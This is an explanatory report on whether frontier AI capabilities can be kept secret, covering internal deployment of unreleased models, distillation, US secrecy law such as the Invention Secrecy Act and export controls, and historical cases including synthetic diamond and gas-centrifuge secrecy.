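# Can Frontier AI Capabilities Stay Secret When Commercial Revenue Funds Their Development?

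## What does it mean for an AI capability to be secret?

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest of its time. As of late 2026, only a few companies build the leading ones, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic fund this work largely by selling access to their models and by raising money from investors who expect those sales to grow. Neither company sells its best model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe unreleased models at both companies that are far more powerful than anything the public can buy.

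Whether a frontier AI capability can stay secret depends partly on what "secret" means. A company may hide that a model exists, admit that it exists but hide how good it is, or publish its test scores but refuse to sell it. It may be hiding these things from competitors, its own government or a foreign one.

### From training to sale

Developers train a model to predict text by adjusting its weights, a very large collection of numbers, over weeks or months of computation. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. The early result is rarely fit for customers. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies keep these versions from the public for that reason. Companies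 add refusal training and filters to the product.

Testing and everyday use can overlap. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, widely during the later stages of its development. This is internal deployment, the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, for research, coding or other work, whether or not the model is ever sold. Stix and colleagues reserve the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks" for its maker, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The wider definition seems better here, since a company can sell a model and still run it internally with fewer safeguards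 and much more computing power.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote code by hand, then copied snippets from chatbots, and later handed whole files to coding agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.

Companies have a model for some months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and the AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes it as normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini to be kept internal for months. Outside testers sometimes get access during this period, but only when companies volunteer it, a weakness that researchers complain about in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each release, and publishes risk reports every three to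 six months between releases. Once a model is released, customers pay for a subscription or connect their own software to the model over the internet. Either way, the weights stay on machines that the company controls, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it.

The money comes from customers, investors and cloud partners. At Anthropic, large business customers and users of Claude Code, its programming tool, together bring in more than half of revenue, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Investors funded the company privately for years and then through a public share sale, for which it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Amazon and Google as providers of capital who also sell the company its infrastructure. All three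 groups learn something about the company. A customer can test what it buys, a shareholder can read audited accounts, and a cloud company knows at least how much computing it rents out.

### Four layers of secrecy

Suppose a company called Larkfield finishes training a model called Heron in January. Secrecy around Heron has four separate layers: Larkfield can hide that the model exists, hide how strong it is, hide how it was made, and restrict access to it.

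Larkfield hides all four through the winter, which has some value as a defence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concedes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret provides some "security through obscurity", but objects to companies imposing risks on a public that does not know about them.

In April Larkfield mentions in a safety report that its engineers rely on an internal model "somewhat better" than its best product. The existence of that model, Heron, is now public, and readers know that it is better than the product but very little about how much. In June a Larkfield mathematician uses Heron to settle a famous conjecture and publishes the proof. Anyone competent can check it, so the world has hard evidence of what Heron can do in one field, though no outsider has used it. The method remains secret, because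 only Larkfield's staff know the training data, the tricks that made reinforcement learning work and the amount of computing, and nobody could recover them by reading the proof.

Larkfield puts Heron on sale in September, and customers measure how capable it is within days. The method still stays hidden, because customers send questions and receive answers but never get access to the weights.

Real cases come close to this. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company reported heavy internal use for coding, agentic work and data generation, a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, and no current plans to release the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", its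 strongest model available outside the company. According to Mills, an unreleased research version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, which an Anthropic mathematician presented in November.

Some of the layers depend on others. A company cannot publish a model's strength without revealing that the model exists, and it cannot sell access without exposing the model's strength. Only the method can stay secret through all of this, at least until someone leaks or steals it. Thefts and accidents also tend to expose one layer at a time. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned some of its method, including details of how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AI Frontiers describes both incidents.

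It is harder to say how much a rival gains from knowing only that Heron can do something. The rival learns that the goal is achievable, which may keep it from working on the wrong question for a year, but it still has to figure out how to achieve it.

### Who withholds, and from whom

Companies and governments withhold AI capabilities in three ways, which are easy to confuse because the public ends up without the model in each case. A trade secret is information that is worth money because competitors lack it. A company refuses to sell on safety grounds when it judges that customers, or whoever steals from them, could do too much harm. Classification is a government's formal decision that information may be shared only with approved people. Unlike the other two, it leaves the company no choice.

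| | The public | Rival companies | Regulators | Foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Kept out, mostly as a side effect | The main target | Kept out unless the law or the company lets them in | Kept out |
| Refusal to sell on safety grounds | No access, but often told the strength | No access, but often told the strength | Usually informed | No access; theft is the worry |
| Classification | Kept out | Kept out unless approved | Only officials with approval | The main target |

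Trade secrets can include more than the recipes for building models. Charnock and colleagues note that even the share of computing a company gives to its internal models could reveal its research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might lead competitors to speed up their own. They propose giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the details. That would work if the company were hiding the information from rivals, but not if it were hiding it from its government. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum essay, gives reasons a company might do the latter, such as fear of a forced slowdown or nationalisation.

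A company that refuses to sell a model on safety grounds often advertises the model's strength. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview announced a "striking leap" in test scores for a model that the company then offered only to certain customers. A company can also withhold some abilities of a model that the public is already using. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which stays invitation-only, but has broader filters that block dangerous requests.

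A company can have both safety and commercial reasons for keeping a capability secret. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic blacked out some passages because they might help people misuse the model and others because they were commercially sensitive. Withholding a model for safety also denies rivals a good tool, and outsiders have few ways to tell how much that influenced the decision. The forum essay raises the worse possibility that a company could call a model badly behaved and keep it for itself. There is no evidence in these cases that Anthropic did so. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and a week later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

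When a government classifies a capability, it decides who may know about it, even if the company would rather sell it. Milder tools, such as a ban on sales to certain countries, restrict access but leave everyone free to discuss how strong the product is. Not everyone in the industry expects governments to push towards secrecy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and seven raised government intervention as something that might stop a company from keeping a powerful model to itself.

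### What selling reveals and what withholding costs

A company that sells a model shows both customers and competitors what the model can do. It also exposes the model to distillation, in which another, usually weaker, model is trained on its outputs. According to the August blog post, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in coding, offensive hacking or biology. A rival can therefore gain part of the capability without learning the method behind it. As one defence, Anthropic shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

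A company that withholds the model avoids all this but gives up the income. How much income it loses, and whether it could absorb the loss, depends on its finances. The prospect of that loss clearly pushes companies toward release, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from this pressure.

Some argue that companies that depend on revenue will have to reveal their capabilities. Ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues make some version of this argument. One interviewee, a startup founder, thought people overrate the chance of secrecy because companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, investors want to see revenue growth, and "holding a model back is expensive." Others added that AI companies know little about most industries, so they can only get the value of a strong model in law or drug discovery, say, through customers who know those fields. The forum essay adds that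 a famous product attracts staff. Anthropic's conduct in September 2026 fits this argument. Its chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down, but the company was considering a new release to answer OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its own share sale, according to three sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). The November pause, which came once the shares were trading, is evidence that this pressure has limits.

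The opposite view is that using the best model internally will become worth more than selling it. This argument depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Stix and colleagues expect that income from selling access "may quickly pale" beside what a company could gain by automating its own researchers. Computing power is scarce, and chips used to serve customers are unavailable for experiments. One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Selling the model would also let competitors use it to speed up their own research, a point raised in twelve of the interviews. As an early sign of the value of internal use, Anthropic's staff reported a mean fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview (cited by Charnock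 and colleagues). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it.

In August and September 2025, 20 interviewees gave Field and colleagues a clear answer about whether companies would publicly release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The researchers invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk were not a random sample, so the split is better evidence of which arguments insiders take seriously than of what will happen.

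A company might also keep its best model secret and still earn money from it, by distilling it into smaller, cheaper models and selling those. One of the interviewed PhD students thought this was the likely course. The forum essay suggests something similar and notes that weaker models also need less security. Larkfield could then earn its revenue from models distilled from Heron and never sell Heron itself. Whether this is profitable depends on the competition. If a rival sells its best model, customers have little reason to pay for Larkfield's second best, and holding Heron back costs Larkfield more each month. If the leading companies all hold back by about the same amount, none of them loses customers by it.

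## What legal powers can a government use to make a private invention secret?

In the cases so far, companies decided what to hide. The US government can override that decision in four main ways, through a secrecy order on a patent application, classification under a presidential order, an export control, or the terms of a contract. Each needs a particular trigger, such as a patent filing or a transfer to a foreigner, and none lets officials declare a private invention secret merely because they find it dangerous. The closest equivalent is Restricted Data, a US legal category for information that is secret from the moment anyone creates it, but it covers only nuclear information.

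Governments usually want this power to protect their lead time over adversaries. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that classifying an advanced weapon prevents an adversary from using the information to build a similar one sooner. The same reasoning applies to a commercial product with military uses, except that its owner loses sales while the secrecy lasts.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

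A patent gives an inventor an exclusive right to an invention for some years in return for publishing a description good enough for a skilled person to build it. Congress first let the Patent Office withhold patents during the First World War, and restored that power in 1940. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended it into peacetime. Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that without the Act, the coming peace treaty with Japan would have automatically released the wartime secrets.

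The Act protects what the previous section called the method. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts how, in 1950, a Navy patent lawyer defended secrecy for an antifouling ship paint. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyse and copy it within a reasonable time, but that the patent application "tells the complete story."

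When someone files a patent application, Patent Office staff compare it with a list of sensitive subjects that defence agencies supply. The current list is classified, but the 1971 edition included solar generators and inflatable boats. Staff show a possible match to the interested agency, and if the agency's head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings when they arrived, because they came from the government or its contractors.

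A secrecy order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, with penalties of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. It lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types. The mildest restricts only disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. Another treats the application like any other classified document, and a general order covers the remaining cases. An inventor can petition for release and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the House committee, only three appeals reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order had ended before the Secretary ruled.

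Withdrawing a patent application does not lift a secrecy order, because the Patent Office holds that the order covers the subject matter and stays in force after the withdrawal. Inventors can avoid an order by publishing before they file. When the National Security Agency (NSA) had to explain an order on an academic's invention in the late 1970s, its director said there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if the academic had published in a journal instead. Nestor argues that a 2013 patent reform widened this loophole, because inventors can now disclose an invention anywhere in the world and still file in the United States within a year.

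### How many orders, and on whom

The House committee counted 3,435 secrecy orders in force in the summer of 1951 and 6,149 at the end of 1958. For the next twenty years the number moved between 4,100 and 5,100. Throughout that time President Truman's emergency declaration of December 1950 was still in effect, so agencies did not have to review or renew the orders. When the emergency lapsed, agencies had to justify each order, and they renewed 3,300. It seems that many of the earlier orders had stayed in force only because no one had to review them.

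The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, publishes recent Patent Office figures on invention secrecy. The data separately list "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest. *Invention Secrecy Activity Rises Slightly* (Aftergood, 2017) covers fiscal 2017, *Invention Secrecy 2018* (Federation of American Scientists, 2018) covers fiscal 2018, and *Invention Secrecy Activity* (Federation of American Scientists) covers fiscal 2020 to 2024. The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September.

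| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

The 2025 row rests on weaker sources. The total and the 18 private orders come from Hansen (2026), *Your patent sucks*, a video by a patent attorney. The 102 new orders and 30 rescinded orders come from the web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), whose date is plainly wrong for its contents. The numbers are consistent with the official 2024 total of 6,471, since adding 102 and subtracting 30 gives the 2025 total of 6,543.

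From 2020 to 2024, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, or about one in nine. Their share varies widely, from half in 2018 to zero in 2024, when the Navy and the Air Force together asked for 281 of the 356 new orders. The jump in 2024 is therefore not evidence that the government was making more private inventions secret. Nestor estimates that orders to private inventors affect less than 0.003% of US patent applications.

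For those few, the damage can be serious. David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, had interested the United Mine Workers in financing production of his rubber-based explosive when he filed for a patent in 1955. He told the House committee that the secrecy order he received in March 1956, which lasted a year, "totally ended" the union's interest.

The Act promises "just compensation", a right that the committee called "more illusory than real". Since 1945 inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department, roughly one for every thousand orders. The department had denied ten, settled three before litigation and five during it. One ended in a private bill in Congress, and the rest were still pending or in court. Defence agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only possible buyer and did not use the invention.

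Large, patient companies did better. International Telephone and Telegraph got $1 million plus annual licence fees for a radar invention, and General Electric got $1,275,000 for another. But much of that money paid for the government's use of the inventions, and little of it can be attributed to the harm of secrecy itself.

### Classification, export controls and contracts

Ordinary classification rests on an executive order, which each president can rewrite. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless it drew on classified information that the developer had received, or the government acquired a "proprietary interest" in it. The current order, Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, has much the same effect because it lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls,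 produced or had someone produce for it. It also exempts basic scientific research with no clear link to national security.

The House committee thought "proprietary interest" was too easy a standard for the government to meet. It also complained that nobody had settled whether a non-exclusive licence, which an agency often gets when it funds research, counted as a property interest under the Invention Secrecy Act. The word "controls" in the present order leaves some room to argue about whether such a licence is enough.

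Officials can always classify their own findings about a private product. In 1948, Moore gave the Navy twenty pounds of his explosive to test. The government classified the test report and sent it to 43 laboratories and contractors, but never to Moore, who learned 19 years later that the test had gone well. Similarly, the White House's June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. A company could therefore sell a model openly while the government keeps its best measurement of that model secret.

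An export control requires a government licence before a product or technical information goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military goods, and a separate set of rules covers commercial goods with military uses. Both extend to technical data, so an engineer may need a licence to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague in the same American building. Because the rules apply to the transfer, the government needs neither a patent application nor a stake in the invention to use them. However, the rules generally exempt published information, and they do not stop Americans from buying the product.

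A company that wants a contract for classified work agrees to secrecy terms, and its staff obtain clearances. These terms can also restrict its ordinary business. Conductron, a Michigan manufacturer, made classified radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The company saw civilian uses for them but told the Air Force in 1970 that it could not inform most engineers that such a material existed. By then it held 27,000 pounds of scrap that it could not simply throw away. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

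Companies do not always mind secrecy orders. According to records that the House committee found in the National Archives, an order often extends a patent monopoly well beyond its normal term, because the term starts only when the patent issues. A contractor selling to one government customer may be content with that.

### Why the courts have hardly tested the Act

A secrecy order on a private inventor is a prior restraint: the government forbids speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The Court has accepted in principle that the government could stop publication of troop ships' sailing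 dates in wartime.

Nestor argues that if the government could not suppress its own classified documents, it should struggle to justify silencing an inventor about an idea that never came from the government. She concedes that some inventions would be dangerous enough to meet the burden, so the Act is more likely to survive as a whole and fail in particular cases. That seems right, but no court has held this.

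By 1980 nobody had brought a First Amendment challenge to the Act, and the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking a secrecy order. The Justice Department's witness declined to tell the House committee whether the Act was constitutional. Nestor's search of legal databases in 2025 found only two relevant cases in which an inventor raised the First Amendment, and in one of them the plaintiff could not identify a secrecy order.

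The other was a suit by Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The government lifted the order before the court considered their free-speech claim. The Air Force argued that the restraint was therefore a past injury, and the court agreed that it had no jurisdiction over the claim. The couple accepted $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

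Inventors therefore have difficulty challenging a secrecy order in court. Once the government lifts the order, they lose standing to challenge it. While it is in force, they risk prison if they disclose too much in bringing the challenge, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep out evidence or end the case. Some courts have been willing to hear such cases behind closed doors, so a challenge is still possible. But an agency that expects to lose can always rescind the order, and in 1978 the NSA dropped two orders on inventors of encryption devices within months of bad publicity. The risk of losing in court may restrain agencies somewhat, even if they rescind orders before a ruling.

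### The transistor and the synthetic diamond

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in December 1947 and at first kept it secret for reasons of its own. Hoddeson (2002), in *True Genius*, describes the work on patents that occupied the following months, including a change of approach to avoid a rejection over an older patent. Only when the company was ready to go public did it approach the armed forces, in June 1948. An exclusive transistor would have given the Army an advantage in communications. Walter Brattain, one of the inventors, later recalled telling the officers that the press would see the device the following week: "They had to take action if they wanted to stop it." (PBS's *Telling the Military* quotes the interview.)

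They did not stop Bell Labs from holding its press conference on 30 June, although the wartime patent-secrecy law was still in force. PBS's *The Big Announcement* describes the press conference as long, technical and rather underwhelming for the reporters.

The government later tried a narrower kind of secrecy. AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary began to license the transistor in 1951, and Bell Labs taught the licensees how to make it at a meeting in April 1952. The proceedings were classified at first, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*, but were later published as a two-volume set that the industry called "Mother Bell's Cookbook". The demand for licences had come from rival electronics firms and from the military. Presumably the military wanted transistors in quantity, and so wanted more than one company to know how to make them.

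The government did intervene in the case of synthetic diamond. H. Tracy Hall made the first verifiable synthetic diamond by a repeatable process at General Electric on 16 December 1954, according to ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society. The company announced the result in 1955 without explaining the method in detail, but Time's *Synthetic Diamonds* reported that the process used a thousand-ton press, a temperature above 5,000°F, carbon and some "other secret material".

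Industrial diamonds mattered for national security because American factories needed them and the country had no supply of its own. It depended on the De Beers cartel, which worked to keep prices high. The Commerce Department, which included the Patent Office, imposed a secrecy order on Hall's press. The Conversable Economist's *Lab Grown Diamonds* (2024) reports that Hall, who had by then left for a university, could not disclose details of the press or use it for further research.

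General Electric's lead lasted about five years. A list of gemology articles in Lang Antiques' *Video Presentation* includes a report on De Beers' own synthetic diamonds in the winter of 1959 and one on the first European plant, in Ireland, in the summer of 1963. *Diamond Synthesis* (Hall, 1960) records that General Electric filed for Hall's American patent in August 1955 but did not receive it until August 1960, after De Beers had made its own diamonds.

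It is hard to know how much sooner De Beers would have succeeded with the recipe, but the order may well have delayed it. While the order restricted the American inventor, it could not prevent independent rediscovery, in which someone with no access to a secret finds it on their own. De Beers had strong commercial reasons to try, and it knew from the announcement that the process was possible and roughly what conditions it required.

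### A model that nobody patents

AI companies have no need to patent their models, because they can sell access while keeping the method hidden. Some of the four powers would apply much more than others to Heron, the unreleased model of the imaginary company Larkfield.

| Power | Could it cover Heron? | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | Only a technique that Larkfield tries to patent | That part of the method |
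| Classification | Only if the government owns, commissions or controls the model; its own test results in any case | Everything, or only the government's measurement of Heron's strength |
| Export control | Yes, without Larkfield's consent | Access and method, from foreigners |
| Contract and clearances | Yes, as far as Larkfield agrees | Whatever the contract covers |

Export control is the strongest of these powers against an unwilling company, and the government used it on commercial AI models in 2026. For a company with customers and engineers from many countries, a ban on foreign access may in practice be close to a ban on release. But the public could still know that Heron exists and how strong it is.

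Contracts could keep much more secret, and the government can make them attractive by being a large customer. A model built to a military specification with public money would also meet the ownership test for classification. The case is harder if Larkfield built a general model with its own revenue and then adapted it for the government. Officials could probably classify the adaptation, but their claim to "control" the underlying model would be weak unless the contract gave them control.

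Free speech would protect Larkfield's publications more than its sales. A paper on how it trained Heron is plainly speech, and so is a page of test results. Selling access looks more like ordinary commerce, which governments restrict all the time. The protection is also useful only to a company that wants to publish. Larkfield would be glad to keep its training method secret anyway, so it might not resist a government order covering only the method, but it would fight one that restricted sales.

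To go further, the government would probably need Congress to pass a law. The Justice Department's witness told the House committee in 1980 that a properly drafted criminal statute could prohibit private people from disclosing defence-related information if the danger were great enough. Without a statute, he said, the government could seek an injunction against a disclosure that posed a grave danger, but only in rare circumstances. It might have "no remedy at all" against a stranger who had signed no agreement with it if the disclosure posed no extraordinary danger.

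## Did secrecy hold for nuclear technology developed by private companies?

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, established a category of secret information called Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the only category under which the US government claims secrecy over a private party's idea without a patent filing, a contract or an export. The Act defines it as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in the category until officials declassify them.

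### A secret from birth

Other defence information becomes classified only when an official acts. In 1967 the New York City Bar Association described such information as "born free" and nuclear data as "born secret". The definition of nuclear data doesn't limit who produced it, so the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme until 1975, took it to cover even a private citizen working at home. Other inventors can avoid secrecy rules by not applying for a patent, but anyone who invents something useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy must either file a patent application, which the government may inspect, or report the invention within six months.

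The legal basis for applying secrecy to private nuclear work is uncertain. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's historian, traced its history in a study printed by the House Committee on Government Operations. In 1947 the Attorney General thought that Congress had probably meant to include private work, but he suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to remove doubt, which Congress never did. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress would have taken so drastic a step without saying so explicitly. Energy officials conceded in 1980 that the law did not punish people for merely possessing Restricted Data, and that they could not make private researchers submit their work for clearance.

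These doubts hardly mattered in the 1950s, because the Commission kept all such research under its own contracts and access agreements. Then several companies proposed to use their own money to develop a new way of enriching uranium.

### What a gas centrifuge does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 2–4%, and bombs need far more. To enrich uranium, engineers turn it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a cylinder spinning at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many of them in a "cascade", in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

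Abajian and Fishman, in *Supplying enriched uranium* (1973), give the most separation that one machine can do in a given time:

δU = πρD(Z/2)(ΔM·V²/2RT)²

Here ρ is the density of the gas, D its diffusivity, Z the length of the cylinder, V the speed of its wall, ΔM the difference in mass between the isotopes, R the gas constant and T the temperature. The maximum output is proportional to the length and to the fourth power of the wall speed, so raising the speed from 350 to 450 metres per second multiplies it by about 2.7. Any physicist could work this out, but the valuable secret was how to build a cylinder that would run that fast for years without vibration destroying it.

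The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge because its trial machines kept breaking down. It chose gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. While a prisoner in the Soviet Union, the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe helped solve the centrifuge's engineering problem with a short, light cylinder that spun like a top. The Commission invited him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, where he did so from 1958 to 1960, unclassified. His machine was 13 inches long and used less than 10 watts (Waters, 2003, *The American Gas Centrifuge*).

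### Why Washington was alarmed

West German and Dutch researchers were developing centrifuges openly. They wanted to make reactor fuel and end their dependence on American supplies. But a cascade that produces reactor fuel can also produce bomb material once its operators rearrange the pipes. Marshall (1959), the Commission's director of classification, warned in a December memo, *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, that the design could give an "unfriendly nation" a way to separate isotopes with little energy.

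Union Carbide, which ran the government's enrichment plants, reported in February 1960 that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. The report is in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Such a plant would fit in a modest building and need about four megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands of megawatts for a diffusion plant. The Atomic Energy Commission's research director told other agencies that some 20 countries could build a plant that made enough uranium for about ten weapons a year.

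American secrecy alone could not solve this, because the Commission judged the German programme the most complete in the world and an American firm could import the machines. A Commission paper, also published by the National Security Archive, describes a company, Thor-Westcliffe, that planned an experimental cascade of imported centrifuges to study their economics. The Commission estimated that a plant built around that model of centrifuge would produce uranium-235 at two to four times the government's price. General Electric thought that $6 million of research could close the gap.

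### The agreement of 1960

Burr (2015) traces the negotiations through declassified records in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London to propose that all four governments classify new centrifuge work. German officials were more willing than Washington had expected, but because West Germany had renounced nuclear weapons, they feared secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme. They also could not lawfully classify anything the British or Dutch left open, so each government's decision depended on the others'. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, preferred ordinary industrial secrecy and thought state secrecy would discourage investment.

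The four governments reached what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement", which the Dutch completed in early 1961, but never signed a treaty. The agreement covered future work, since German scientists had already published a good deal. The American classification guide listed cascade and plant designs as secret, along with improved machines, including those with wall speeds of 400 metres per second or more. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, thought the unpublished practical know-how might be the key to restricting the technology.

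The attempt to keep the method secret soon drew public attention to what it could do. Someone leaked the talks to a trade newsletter, and on 11 October 1960 the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* put the story on their front pages. One headline read "U.S. Asks Secrecy on 'Cheap' A-Bomb". Two days later the West German government confirmed the policy at a press conference. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, had told Congress that keeping the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

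### How the Commission treated American firms

McCone had said in June 1960 that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge without classification. The Commission could not easily refuse, since European companies were free to do the same work. It offered the two companies permits instead. Under the staff's proposal, a company could see the government's secret centrifuge data if it followed the security rules, handed over all its technical data and licensed its inventions to the government for royalties.

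At first, a company that didn't want the government's data could have stayed outside the scheme. In November, staff proposed closing that gap, and from April 1961 the rules applied whether or not a company wanted access. The Commission's secrecy rules therefore covered even a firm developing its own ideas with its own money. Several companies objected, in particular to surrendering their data.

By 1964 the Commission's contractors had overtaken the private firms, and its staff proposed to deny those firms access to government data while continuing to control the firms' own data. The staff considered forbidding private people to share or receive any centrifuge data, but rejected the idea because it would have raised, "in the sharpest focus", the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation. They instead drafted a rule on "Private Restricted Data". The New York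 City Bar Association and the American Civil Liberties Union attacked it as unconstitutional, and the Commission shelved it in 1969 after five years of revisions.

The Commission kept private industry out of enrichment for a time. Electro-Nucleonics, a New Jersey company, had wanted to separate isotopes but instead gained the right to build and sell a centrifuge for purifying influenza vaccine. That centrifuge was developed from the government's programme.

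In 1971 the government reversed its policy and gave seven firms access to its classified technology, because it wanted private companies to pay for the next enrichment plants. Abajian and Fishman, executives at Electro-Nucleonics, complained that detailed costs were still secret, so companies could neither plan nor approach investors properly. They had an obvious interest in declassification, but it is hard to see how anyone could have financed a billion-dollar plant without those figures.

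The American centrifuge earned almost nothing from uranium. According to Waters, machines became about a hundred times more productive within ten years, yet the government abandoned its half-built plant in Ohio in 1985. He blames a shrinking market, a worldwide glut and hopes for a laser method, so secrecy was at most a minor cause. In Europe, the same technology became a business under secrecy. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their research in 1970 and formed the company Urenco. According to the US regulator's page *gas centrifuge*, Urenco and the Russians later developed the process commercially on a large scale.

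### How A. Q. Khan took the design

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for the centrifuge project. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the plant in Almelo, helping translate German documents on an advanced machine. He offered his services to Pakistan's government and returned home at the end of 1975, taking designs and knowledge of the companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

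For about fifteen years, no determined outsider had obtained the centrifuge method. Khan got it without buying a centrifuge or examining Urenco's product, because he worked for a supplier and had access to the documents. He also needed specialised equipment, which, as Burr explains, his organisation had to buy through secret networks. Pakistan had a working enrichment programme within a few years, and Khan's organisation later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea.

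Union Carbide's estimates of how long a country would need to build a centrifuge plant for weapons give some idea of how much time secrecy had gained. The company revised them in 1964.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
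| Little industry, such as Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it | 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

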